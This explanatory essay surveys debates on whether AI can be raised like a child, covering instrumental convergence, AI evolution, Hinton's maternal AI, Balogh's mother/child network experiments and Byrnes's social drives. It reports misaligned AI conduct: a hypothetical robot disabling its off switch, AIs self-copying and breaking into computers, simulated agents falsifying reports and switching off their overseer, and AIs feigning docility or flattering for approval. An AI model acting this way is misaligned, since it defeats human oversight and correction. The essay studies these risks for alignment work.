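Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, made this objection in 2008 and called the mistake the detached lever fallacy. The name comes from a science-fiction plot he had heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They move its control lever to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be in the alien ship.

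Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing works through inherited machinery that responds to kindness. People notice the upbringing because some families are kinder than others, but they overlook the machinery because practically every child has it. A lizard lacks this machinery, so the same upbringing would not affect it the way it affects a child.

He supports this with a principle from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs all the genetic machinery of a permanently furry animal, plus more to sense the cold and trigger the growth. An observer may miss this extra machinery and attribute the fur to the weather alone. In the same way, a child who becomes kind after kind treatment needs more machinery than a creature that is kind regardless. It should therefore be easier to build a machine that is simply kind than one that becomes kind if people bring it up well. An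 engineer who can't build the simpler machine has no reason to expect the more complex one to arise by itself.

Children also do more than copy the people around them. When they grow up among people who speak a makeshift mixture of languages, they develop a language with a full grammar that no adult taught them. Human brains respond to particular experiences in particular ways, and another mind could respond differently to the same experience. Yudkowsky's extreme case is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and would still want this after a childhood with devoted parents.

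Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?* they give the example of the New Soviet Man, the perfectly selfless citizen whom the Soviet authorities hoped to create through education. They argue that the project failed because human psychology is less malleable than its planners thought.

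This evidence about people is mildly encouraging about the superintelligent baby, since a bad education would not easily erase the baby's inherited sympathies either. The evidence is weaker for AI, because Soviet teachers could only talk to their pupils and reward or punish them, whereas developers directly change the connections inside a network. So an AI might resist its training less than Soviet children did. The example still shows that the result of an education depends on the pupil, which is all that the detached lever argument requires.

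### Whether empathy was an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a longer page on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect an AI to develop empathy. They begin with the wince people feel when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. They offer a guess about how it evolved, and think the true history is probably more complicated. Human ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but because each individual's brain worked much like everyone else's, they could find out what someone else was likely to think or feel by imagining themselves in the same position. The imagined feelings were never fully separate from their own, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

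An AI can't take this shortcut because it does not start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn from scratch how people react to a stubbed toe. It could therefore become very good at predicting human suffering without ever finding it unpleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares think that culture added further accidents. They attribute the end of most slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to the same teaching, and its history would have increasingly diverged from human history.

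However, an accidental history does not make the outcome rare. Eyes have evolved many times, each time through a different series of accidents. In the LessWrong discussion *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter found a similar list of causes unconvincing because it relied on the assumption that kindness is too odd for other processes to produce often. Hanson once asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. According to *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Yudkowsky answered that this was not really a miracle, because people were judging the path that had led to their own values. On that view, the human outcome needs no special luck, but a different process would probably lead to different values.

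Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* explains empathy as much less of an accident. An animal learns to predict which situations will be good or bad for it. If its brain represents another animal's injury in much the same way as its own, the other animal's injury will also feel somewhat bad to it. An AI that learned to predict its own rewards might develop something similar.

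But imagining what others feel does not always lead to sympathy. A commenter in *I expected quite different argument for empathy* describes nearly losing a strategy game, then suddenly turning it around and enjoying the dismay they imagined their opponent felt. Something else must determine whether another person's distress is painful or pleasant to us, and anyone who wanted a kind AI would have to supply that as well.

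### What a learner gets from human text

When Yudkowsky described the detached lever, he imagined programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line, and he asked whether they would write the code for a sullen teenager. Nobody builds language models like that. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts human writing well, and the network develops whatever internal machinery it needs to do so. Human feelings influenced nearly all of that writing, so some of the machinery must represent human feelings. Model raising would therefore start with something quite unlike a paperclip maximiser.

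Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. This is true, since drunkenness is a physical condition caused by alcohol. But an AI that imitates a mathematician so well that all its proofs are correct is doing mathematics. Kindness might resemble either case. Safety depends on whether the AI would keep behaving kindly in circumstances very different from its training, especially if it no longer had to please anyone. Only studying trained models can show whether it would.

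Hanson also asked Yudkowsky to agree that a grown AI would at least depend on the environment its makers had raised it in. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it would do so in whatever way its programmers had arranged. This is compatible with model raising, because the builders of a language model have made it depend heavily on its training text. However, the model's basic response to that text is to get better at predicting it. Many children who suffer abuse grow up to treat their own children well, whereas a network that trains on descriptions of abuse gets better at describing abuse. By the same logic, stories about a kind grandfather would make it better at predicting kind grandfathers. Aydin and colleagues assume that if an "I" is always present in the stories, the model will behave as that "I" would. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

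The objection is also a problem for those who trust the superintelligent baby. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case as the claim that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it evolved or was trained. Human brains evolved among people of similar ability, but the baby would grow up in circumstances that no human brain has faced. Anyone who uses this argument against AI needs some other reason to think that the baby's inherited motives would carry over to those circumstances.

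### Where an AI and a child differ

Even if an AI responded well to its upbringing, the comparison with a child would be imperfect. Children depend on particular people for years and normally come to love them. AI systems also depend on people, and Catherine Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* lists the mines, power grids, servers and repairs they need. It argues that an AI would have to understand human goals to get the cooperation of the people who provide these things. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about them, as a swindler does. Its need for people restrains it only while the need lasts, and may give it a reason to become independent. A child's attachment usually continues after the need has gone, so it is a more lasting safeguard. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to a mother and humanity to her baby, which keeps the attachment but makes humans the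 dependent ones.

Children also grow slowly. Stinson's chapter is about a Ted Chiang story in which people raise digital beings from birth to adolescence, and one carer concludes that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense a person gains from twenty years in the world. Language models have acquired a good deal of common sense much faster, by training on about a thousand times as much language as a child meets in ten years. Slow growth gives parents years to notice a cruel streak while the child is still weak, but developers may learn what an AI can do only after they have trained it. However, developers who dislike the result can change the training and train the AI again, much as Turing proposed, unless an early failure is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem would be more solvable with decades of work and unlimited retries, but they don't expect people to have unlimited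 retries.

Being able to copy an AI can make it safer or more dangerous. Siblings often turn out very differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the variety of human values as a bad sign, because engineers need results they can repeat. Exact copies of an AI start with the same dispositions, so engineers can learn about all the copies by testing one. But any fault the tests miss will be in every copy, and thousands of copies might act on it at once. Among humans, cruel people usually face others who would stop them. Copying therefore favours the AI only if testing is reliable, and otherwise the variety among children is safer.

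The child has the advantage of belonging to our species, mainly because parents and children have the same kind of brain. Parents can often guess what a child feels by remembering how they felt, and the child can learn to understand them in the same way. With an AI, this method can mislead people into seeing human feelings behind fluent sentences that were produced quite differently. But belonging to the same species guarantees little. Conjecture warns that empathy is not a "silver bullet", since people have it and still wage wars and treat their enemies with terrible cruelty. Rini worries that a machine might reject human morality as unsuited to its own nature. A child with an IQ in the thousands might raise the same objection, though an ordinary child hardly could.

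The most important difference in the AI's favour, which Millidge stressed, is that developers can inspect and retrain it. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, and this is still largely true. But developers can record every number in a network, test it in thousands of invented situations and change it if they dislike what they find.

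People would give up part of this advantage if they took the comparison with a child as moral advice. Rini opposes tinkering with machines' digital brains, and Stinson suggests that people should perhaps trust a well-parented AI instead of trying to control it. Their advice is reasonable if the machine has interests, but following it would mean accepting a risk for the machine's sake.

People with bad intentions can also retrain an AI, and perhaps eventually the AI could retrain itself. Aydin and colleagues want to make a model's values inseparable from its skills, partly to make the model hard to corrupt. If they succeeded, its developers would also find it harder to correct values that turned out to be wrong.

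### Why an AI has no mental age

Early intelligence tests gave each child a mental age, the age at which an average child did equally well. Psychologists divided this by the child's real age and multiplied by 100 to get the IQ, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Mental age was useful because children's abilities tend to develop together, so someone who knew a child's mental age could make a fair guess about the child's vocabulary, arithmetic and common sense.

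An AI's abilities don't develop together in this way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child to show where AI still falls short. She told the first two at an event described by the John Templeton Foundation. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control, and Gopnik thinks it gives the wrong idea of current AI. She prefers the tale of travellers who claim to make soup from stones while the villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken. In her view, language models likewise owe their richness to the millions of people who wrote their training text or helped to train them. She regards them as a cultural technology, like writing, printing and libraries. If she is right, the comparison with a child fails from the start, because a cultural technology isn't something people bring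 up.

Gopnik's evidence comes partly from tests with children. In one online experiment, her team showed four-year-olds machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks but not others (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Different machines worked in different ways, so remembering a familiar toy was not enough. The team wanted to compare the children with large AI models on simple problems that were new to both. At the Templeton event, Gopnik summed up the general pattern by saying that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new, adults less so, and large models "terrible".

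This description of current models is too sweeping. They do work in mathematics and programming that few adults could match, some of it original. Gopnik has also long made similar comparisons. In *Possible Minds*, Gopnik (2019) wrote that the most sophisticated AIs were far from solving problems that four-year-olds find easy, and those AIs are now out of date.

Her point about exploration has held up better. She said she would change her mind about a system that explored the outside world by itself and revised its beliefs accordingly, as a two-year-old does. AI agents already do something like this inside computers when they test a program and change their plans, but a toddler does it with cups, stairs and other people. Children also need far less instruction. *The Order Is The Message* notes that people still surpass language models in certain competencies after encountering only a fraction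 as much language, so a shortage of text can't explain why the models fall behind.

A test designed for people can also mislead when an AI takes it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do and how researchers could measure it better. A child who does well on a vocabulary test has usually learned the words by talking to people, and has learned much else in the process, whereas a language model can get the same score without those other abilities.

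Suppose that an AI solves mathematical problems as well as a specialist but does worse than a four-year-old with an unfamiliar toy. No twelve-year-old has that combination of abilities, so averaging the results into a mental age of twelve would understate the AI's mathematical ability and overstate its skill with the toy. The figure could also make the AI seem safer than it is. The superintelligent baby is harmless during a recognisable infancy, but an AI might be able to manipulate people or break into computers while still failing at things that small children find easy.

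## The case that an AI without an evolutionary past has no reason to attack

An AI without a child's inherited kindness may also lack the jealousy, greed and taste for power that children inherit. Some writers therefore think it would have little reason to attack anyone, so it would hardly need a conscience.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal get what it wants but don't determine what it wants. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and leave more offspring, so people came to associate it with ambition. AI systems have no such history, so Zador and LeCun conclude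 that an AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the males, but not the females, sometimes fight over mates. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. This is a good reason to separate intelligence from the desire to dominate, but a weaker reason to separate it from self-preservation, because peaceful elephants also try to stay alive.

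The argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which pessimists use to show that a very intelligent machine need not be kind. By the same reasoning, the machine need not be cruel or ambitious. The two sides disagree about which goals AIs will have and what they would do to achieve them.

### Selection by people

Dan Hendrycks, whose argument about selfish AIs came up earlier, says that AI does have an evolutionary history. Boudry and Friederich (2024), replying in Philosophical Studies, begin by accepting much of what he says. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Commercial AI meets all three, since models differ, new models build on old ones, and companies copy the successes and abandon the failures.

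These conditions are only a minimum. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes evolving populations as more or less Darwinian in several respects. In a typical Darwinian population, small random changes accumulate over many generations, and offspring inherit their traits only from their parents. AI fits this pattern poorly because engineers make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow improvements from their competitors, which leaves a model with no clear line of descent.

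The most important difference is who does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions don't specify this, so dog breeding satisfies them as well as life in the wild does, but with very different results. Breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce, and owners often put down a dog that attacks someone, so most breeds have become friendly. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release, and people mostly want obedient and helpful ones.

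Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that AIs undergo selection. He then predicts that they will be selfish, but we should expect that only from selection in the narrow sense, blind selection in the wild.

Hendrycks might answer that companies under pressure will choose the most effective AI even if it is dangerous. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and governments require it. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. However, the industry could learn from its accidents because they killed only a tiny fraction of humanity, and an accident with a superintelligence might kill nearly everyone. Boudry and Friederich add that AI has many more uses than aircraft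 and engineers understand it less well.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could deliberately select for deadly machines, just as people have bred vicious dogs. Old instincts are also hard to breed out. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry points out that cattle and sheep still resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He contrasts them with a Douglas Adams character, a cow that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners. Boudry thinks AI developers should perhaps aim for this degree of submission, so that an AI never resists being switched off. Developers would at least have an easier start than cattle breeders, because AI has no wild ancestors.

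An intelligent AI might work out what its makers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would want to deceive them only if it were already selfish, so the objection seems to assume its conclusion. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks selfishness comes only from natural selection. But an AI might have another reason to protect itself, and *The Selfish Machine* sets aside the main candidate, instrumental convergence.

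### How a harmless goal can lead to harm

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up instrumental convergence in the remark "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he answers LeCun by name, saying that a machine will pursue survival and resources as steps towards whatever objective it has, whether or not engineers build in a desire for them.

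Suppose that a very capable robot has the single goal of keeping an office supplied with coffee for ten years. Each month there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off permanently. The chance that it will still be running after 120 months is

0.99^120 ≈ 0.30

If the robot can disable its off switch, it can raise this chance from 30% to nearly 100%, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. For the same reason, the robot would benefit from getting its own power supply, a large stock of coffee and a way to stop the staff if they try to interfere. It doesn't hate the staff or fear death. It would even let someone destroy it if a better coffee machine were ready to take over, which an animal with a survival instinct would not do.

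Now suppose the robot only has to fetch one cup in the next five minutes. At the same rate, the chance that someone will switch it off in that time is about one in a million, so disabling the switch would not be worth the time. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that has long-term goals and keeps pursuing them. The AI must also be powerful enough to succeed, and its goals must give too little weight to what people would permit. Russell's claim that any objective will do is too strong. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, an early proponent of the argument, made an exception for AIs that their makers had "explicitly constructed otherwise".

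The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a machine could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that such a machine, like the superintelligence told to cure cancer, could understand those problems and still have no goal that gave it a reason to avoid causing them.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry develops this objection by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are lasting drives that belong to a single self and include a strong urge to survive. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that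 a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks and then stop, with no lasting individual among them.

One reader replied that AI had been only a chatbot a year earlier, that agents now pursued goals for about an hour, and that this time was doubling roughly every seven months. An agent that works on a task for longer doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal of its own. But the coffee robot needs only the ability to keep making plans for the same result, not a self or an urge to survive. A system of short-lived models could do this too, much as a company can pursue a strategy for decades while its employees change.

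Boudry is right that greater intelligence does not automatically produce long-range goals. People may give an AI such goals anyway, because one that can run a business for years is more useful than one that must wait for instructions. Whether instrumental convergence makes AI dangerous therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to build.

### Evolution outside human control

Another answer is that AIs could acquire an evolutionary history. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would gradually take control of the selection of AIs away from humans. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they do better whenever they could benefit from a crime without being caught. Their designs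 spread, even if hardly anyone wanted criminal AIs. Once AIs develop other AIs, many generations could pass in minutes. Hendrycks doesn't expect kinship or reciprocity to make AIs care about people, as they made human ancestors care about each other, because AIs are not our relatives and might eventually stop needing us.

His definition of selfishness covers any behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, counts as selfish because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish too. Evidence that an AI is selfish in this sense is not evidence that it would exterminate people, although something can be deadly without meaning to be.

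An experiment shows how selection can produce a trait that nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of twenty AI agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it.

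Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, because agents that wrote less also made more errors. Accuracy ended at 67% in a comparison group where the researchers replaced agents at random, so the altered copying alone doesn't explain the fall. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not have been scheming.

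The result weakens the comparison with dog breeding, since the people who set the market's rules got bad arithmetic without selecting for it. But bad arithmetic is very different from a desire for power, and the researchers controlled all the copying.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a broader warning in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, where people control selection and reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where people control neither. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasons for doubting that people could remain the breeders. Farmers have selected animals for traits that don't help them escape, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which might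 help them escape. Any imperfect attempt to control copying would also favour the AIs best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Such an AI would not need to be superintelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An AI that copied itself efficiently could eventually take resources that people need to live.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence because a chess program has no information about the people who operate it, as Boudry and Friederich say. He has a better answer to the worry that many different users now modify and copy AIs. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes also shaped crops and dogs, but humans were still doing the selecting. He applies the same point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI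 system that rewrites its own code and keeps successful versions, because people chose the programming tests that determine success.

Boudry and Friederich also expect a superintelligence to direct its own evolution, instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would not necessarily make it safe. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation one action succeeds, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, the population grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose it. If a fraction f choose it instead, the loss of growth in each generation is

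R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 but the test that agents use to judge their own improvements treats 0.5 as ideal, they will move towards f = 0.5. R is about 0.19 there, so typical growth per generation is about 18% below the best possible. Lo and Zhao show that trying more variants only brings the agents to the wrong target sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. In this model, natural selection can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Deliberate selection by people or AIs is therefore only as good as the test it uses.

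Evolution could make AIs dangerous in the way that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) fear in *Reply to Boudry* only if AIs copied themselves, the copies differed and passed on their differences, and they competed without people deciding which survived. The three point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have broken into other computers to do it, but they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone also isn't enough, because selection can't change a population of identical copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to meeting such conditions, because it is otherwise hard to enforce a line between AIs that people select, as breeders do, and AIs that compete on their own, as organisms do in an ecosystem.

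Boudry partly agrees with those who fear an AI attack. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, and thinks some will probably escape human control one day anyway. He expects a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He admits one important exception: humans helped drive many large animals to extinction. An escaped superintelligence might be more like those humans than like a parasite. Boudry replies that it would have to compete with other AIs still on our side, so his optimism depends on having well-behaved AIs that can match it.

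### When a conscience would matter less

If Zador, LeCun, Boudry and Friederich are right, an AI could lack every protective motive and still have no reason to attack. People need guilt and sympathy partly to restrain their desires for revenge, status and power. A machine without those desires would have less need for them. It might be safer than the superintelligent baby, which would inherit both the desires and the feelings that restrain them.

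The coffee robot also has no drive for revenge or status, but it would still be dangerous, and concern for the staff is one thing that could stop it from harming them. An AI can therefore be safe without protective motives only while people control which AIs get copied, and only if it has no long-range goals or its goals already make it defer to people.

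## Proposals to give AI human-like care

Some researchers want to build protective motives into AI, so that it would look after people even when nobody could make it. They don't want to depend on people controlling every AI, or on the AIs' goals staying modest.

### Hinton's maternal AI

The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. Since a conference speech in August 2025, he has argued that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", including in a 2026 lecture in Vienna. Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people, so he looked for a case in which a weaker party influences a stronger one, and chose a baby and its mother. A baby can't force or outwit its mother, but she gets up at night when it cries because she cares about it.

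ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a news agency report from Tenerife, contrasts this maternal AI with an obedient assistant. It also compares AI to a tiger cub that may grow up and eat its owners. An owner who can't make the grown tiger weaker has to hope it won't want to attack. Hinton likewise gives up on humans staying stronger than AI and proposes trying to influence what it wants.

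A drawback of this idea is that a mother doesn't obey her baby. She responds to its crying, but she also decides when it sleeps and what it may put in its mouth. People with an AI mother might be safe and comfortable but have no say in the decisions that matter most. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same 2025 conference, called Hinton's idea the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

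A mother's care is selective, like other evolved forms of care, and she may hurt others to defend her young. An AI with a faithful copy of this instinct might be devoted to its developers or users and indifferent to everyone else, so engineers would have to make it treat all of humanity as its young.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". He added that he could see no other way for people to coexist with a superintelligence that had intentions of its own. By October 2026 he was questioning whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last if the AI could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Hinton has suggested that a caring AI would not want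 to switch off its care, but whether he is right depends on how such an AI would judge the change. He still insists that developers try, and told The Telegraph that "we're toast" if they don't make AI care about people.

### A mother network and a child network

Csaba Balogh, a data scientist in Hungary, has tried to turn the proposal into a method. Balogh argues that a machine has to learn care before it can act as a mother, so in the experiments the AI is the child. A "mother" network trains a "child" network to put other people's needs first. Balogh then removes the mother network and measures whether the child network's care survives the removal, new situations and further learning.

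The experiments take place in a very small simulated world. People become thirsty and ask for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned. At each step the child can give someone water, replace poisoned water with clean, or work on a task of its own that earns a reward. It can also do a faster version of that task, which earns a larger reward but uses up the time left for helping.

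Balogh first shows that a child without special training would be indifferent to the thirsty people. If its reward doesn't depend on what happens to them, it learns the same things even when every harm is relabelled as a benefit, so care has to come from something outside the child's own reward.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm. Suppose that bringing water earns 3 points of thanks, the child's own task earns r, and neglecting a thirsty person costs c. Neglect then pays better whenever

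r > 3 + c

A penalty of 1,000 therefore works only until the child's own task is worth more than 1,003. Balogh uses a veto instead. People specify in advance what counts as harm, and the child learns to give every action a score between 0 and 1 for its effect on others. It may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the least harmful ones if none do. It chooses between the remaining actions based on its own reward, so no reward, however large, can make it choose a forbidden action.

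The score has to account for later steps. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child works on its own task now, it harms nobody immediately, but on the next step it can only poison the thirsty person or let the deadline pass. Working on the task therefore scores 0.2, and the veto allows only replacing the water.

In the main test, the mother trained the child in a world with two people and left once the child's scores were accurate enough. The child then moved to a world with four people, and Balogh raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the veto blocked every action it should have. Harm stayed at the small level that even a perfect helper could not have avoided. The child could help strangers because its scores depended on each person's situation, not on who they were. An earlier version that learned the names of two people failed with a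 new person in a quarter to a third of cases.

Balogh also tested whether bad influences could wear the scores down. Suppose a fraction f of the child's later lessons come from a source that gives everything a score of 1. The score for leaving someone thirsty then drifts from 0.2 towards

0.2(1 − f) + f

This reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. As the formula predicts, the child's judgement held when 35% of its lessons were bad and failed when 40% were.

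Other trials went worse. In one, Balogh gave the child a way to falsify the reports about thirsty people. A child that had learned from those reports falsified them almost constantly and did 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reports showed none. A child that had learned to judge people's actual condition did not do this. In another trial, the child could switch its mother off. It had reason to do so whenever thanks were worth less than about 82% as much as its own task, and it often did when the task was worth 6 and thanks were worth 3.

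The veto answers one of Hinton's demands, that an AI's concern for people should outrank its concern for itself. But it differs from a mother's love because it works whatever the child would otherwise prefer. The guarantee also assumes that nothing tampers with the veto, and Balogh has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep it, so Hinton's doubt about self-rewriting machines remains unresolved. The experiments also use a tiny world in which the child is given a description of who needs what. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old scores permitted harmful actions. An AI that deals with real people would have to work out from their words that they need help, and the experiments don't test that.

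### How an innate drive could produce sympathy

Byrnes, who expects a superintelligence to be ruthless by default, hopes to make an AI that wants to treat people well and would not need to be restrained. He studies a hypothetical AI that learns much as the human brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, begins with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce innate drives. These drives act as a reward signal, as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to do whatever has earned it a high score. Eating when hungry gives a positive reward, and pain gives a negative one.

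The learning part turns these rewards into desires. *Social drives 1*, one of Byrnes's essays, defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and therefore came to seem good in itself. A hungry mouse that eats cheese gets a reward and learns to want cheese. If the reward stopped coming, the desire would fade.

Conjecture suggests that empathy develops by itself, when an animal's reaction to its own injuries spreads to the injuries of others. But a brain that never stops learning would soon discover that other people's injuries don't hurt it, and the reaction would disappear. Byrnes concludes that humans must have a circuit that keeps producing real rewards and punishments in response to what other people feel.

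It is hard to see how genes could specify such a circuit. Everything a person knows about a friend consists of patterns that the cortex formed during that person's life, and the hypothalamus has no key to them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes first published in 2024, proposes a way around this:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and signal that the brain is dealing with another person. The brain learns to produce the same signal when it merely thinks of someone, much as people who fear spiders become nervous when they hear that one is behind them.
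2. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes the brain ignore the feelings coming from its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person.
3. A part of the brain that has learned to recognise the person's own pleasure and displeasure responds to the represented feeling, so the hypothalamus can detect that someone else seems happy or unhappy.
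4. The hypothalamus turns this into a reward or a punishment.

In simplified form, the last step is

reward = s × a × v

where v is how pleased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pain makes v negative, so it hurts to see. With an enemy, the two minus signs cancel and the pain is enjoyable. This would explain why imagining a defeated opponent's dismay can be a pleasure, which is a puzzle for theories that treat empathy as simple imitation.

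Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces the wish for approval. It responds most strongly when another person looks at us or speaks to us, which is usually when that person is thinking about us, so we learn to want people to feel pleased when they think of us. Later, just imagining what someone we admire would think has a similar effect, and Byrnes traces pride and much of people's respect for social rules to this. He is confident about the general division of the brain but calls the circuit speculative, and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus it might be.

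### From the brain to a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers wrote these drives into an AI's reward function. He would leave out the enemy setting, so that s was always positive and the AI never enjoyed anyone's suffering. But because the circuit detects other people's emotions through the observer's own, an AI that had never felt spite might have trouble recognising it in others.

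Sympathy is dangerous without the wish for approval. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. A maternal AI that cared only about keeping the baby content has the same problem. Most people would not do this to a friend. Byrnes attributes this to the wish for approval, which leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes as well as in making them happy. But an AI that craved approval might get it by flattering people or altering their brains. To avoid this, it would have to take pride in actually being honest, which is harder to learn than appearing honest.

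Byrnes describes two ways in which people come to take pride in something. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and therefore admires others who do. The first way gives programmers little control, since an AI that wants someone's admiration will learn whatever wins it. Byrnes prefers the second. He would make an AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they did not want to hear it. Byrnes expects this plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less.

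Much of the engineering is missing. The reward function depends on identifying which of the AI's learned concepts stand for human emotions. Programmers might let the AI watch a great deal of video and then search its learned concepts for these, but nobody has a theory of emotions detailed enough to guide the search. Video could give an AI sympathy, but to develop a wish for approval it would have to interact with real people.

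The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right beings. Humans can fail to see others as people, and they can waste concern on teddy bears. Sympathy encourages the first mistake because watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people feel better if they look away or decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. A superintelligence with human sympathy could avoid a lot of distress by ignoring us.

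Programmers would also have to decide when to stop teaching the AI. If they go on rewarding it for what looks like honesty, it will eventually find situations in which it is rewarded for something other than real honesty. If they stop, its idea of honesty may no longer fit its view of the world once it has learned enough to see things very differently. Byrnes leans towards continuing, partly because human societies do so.

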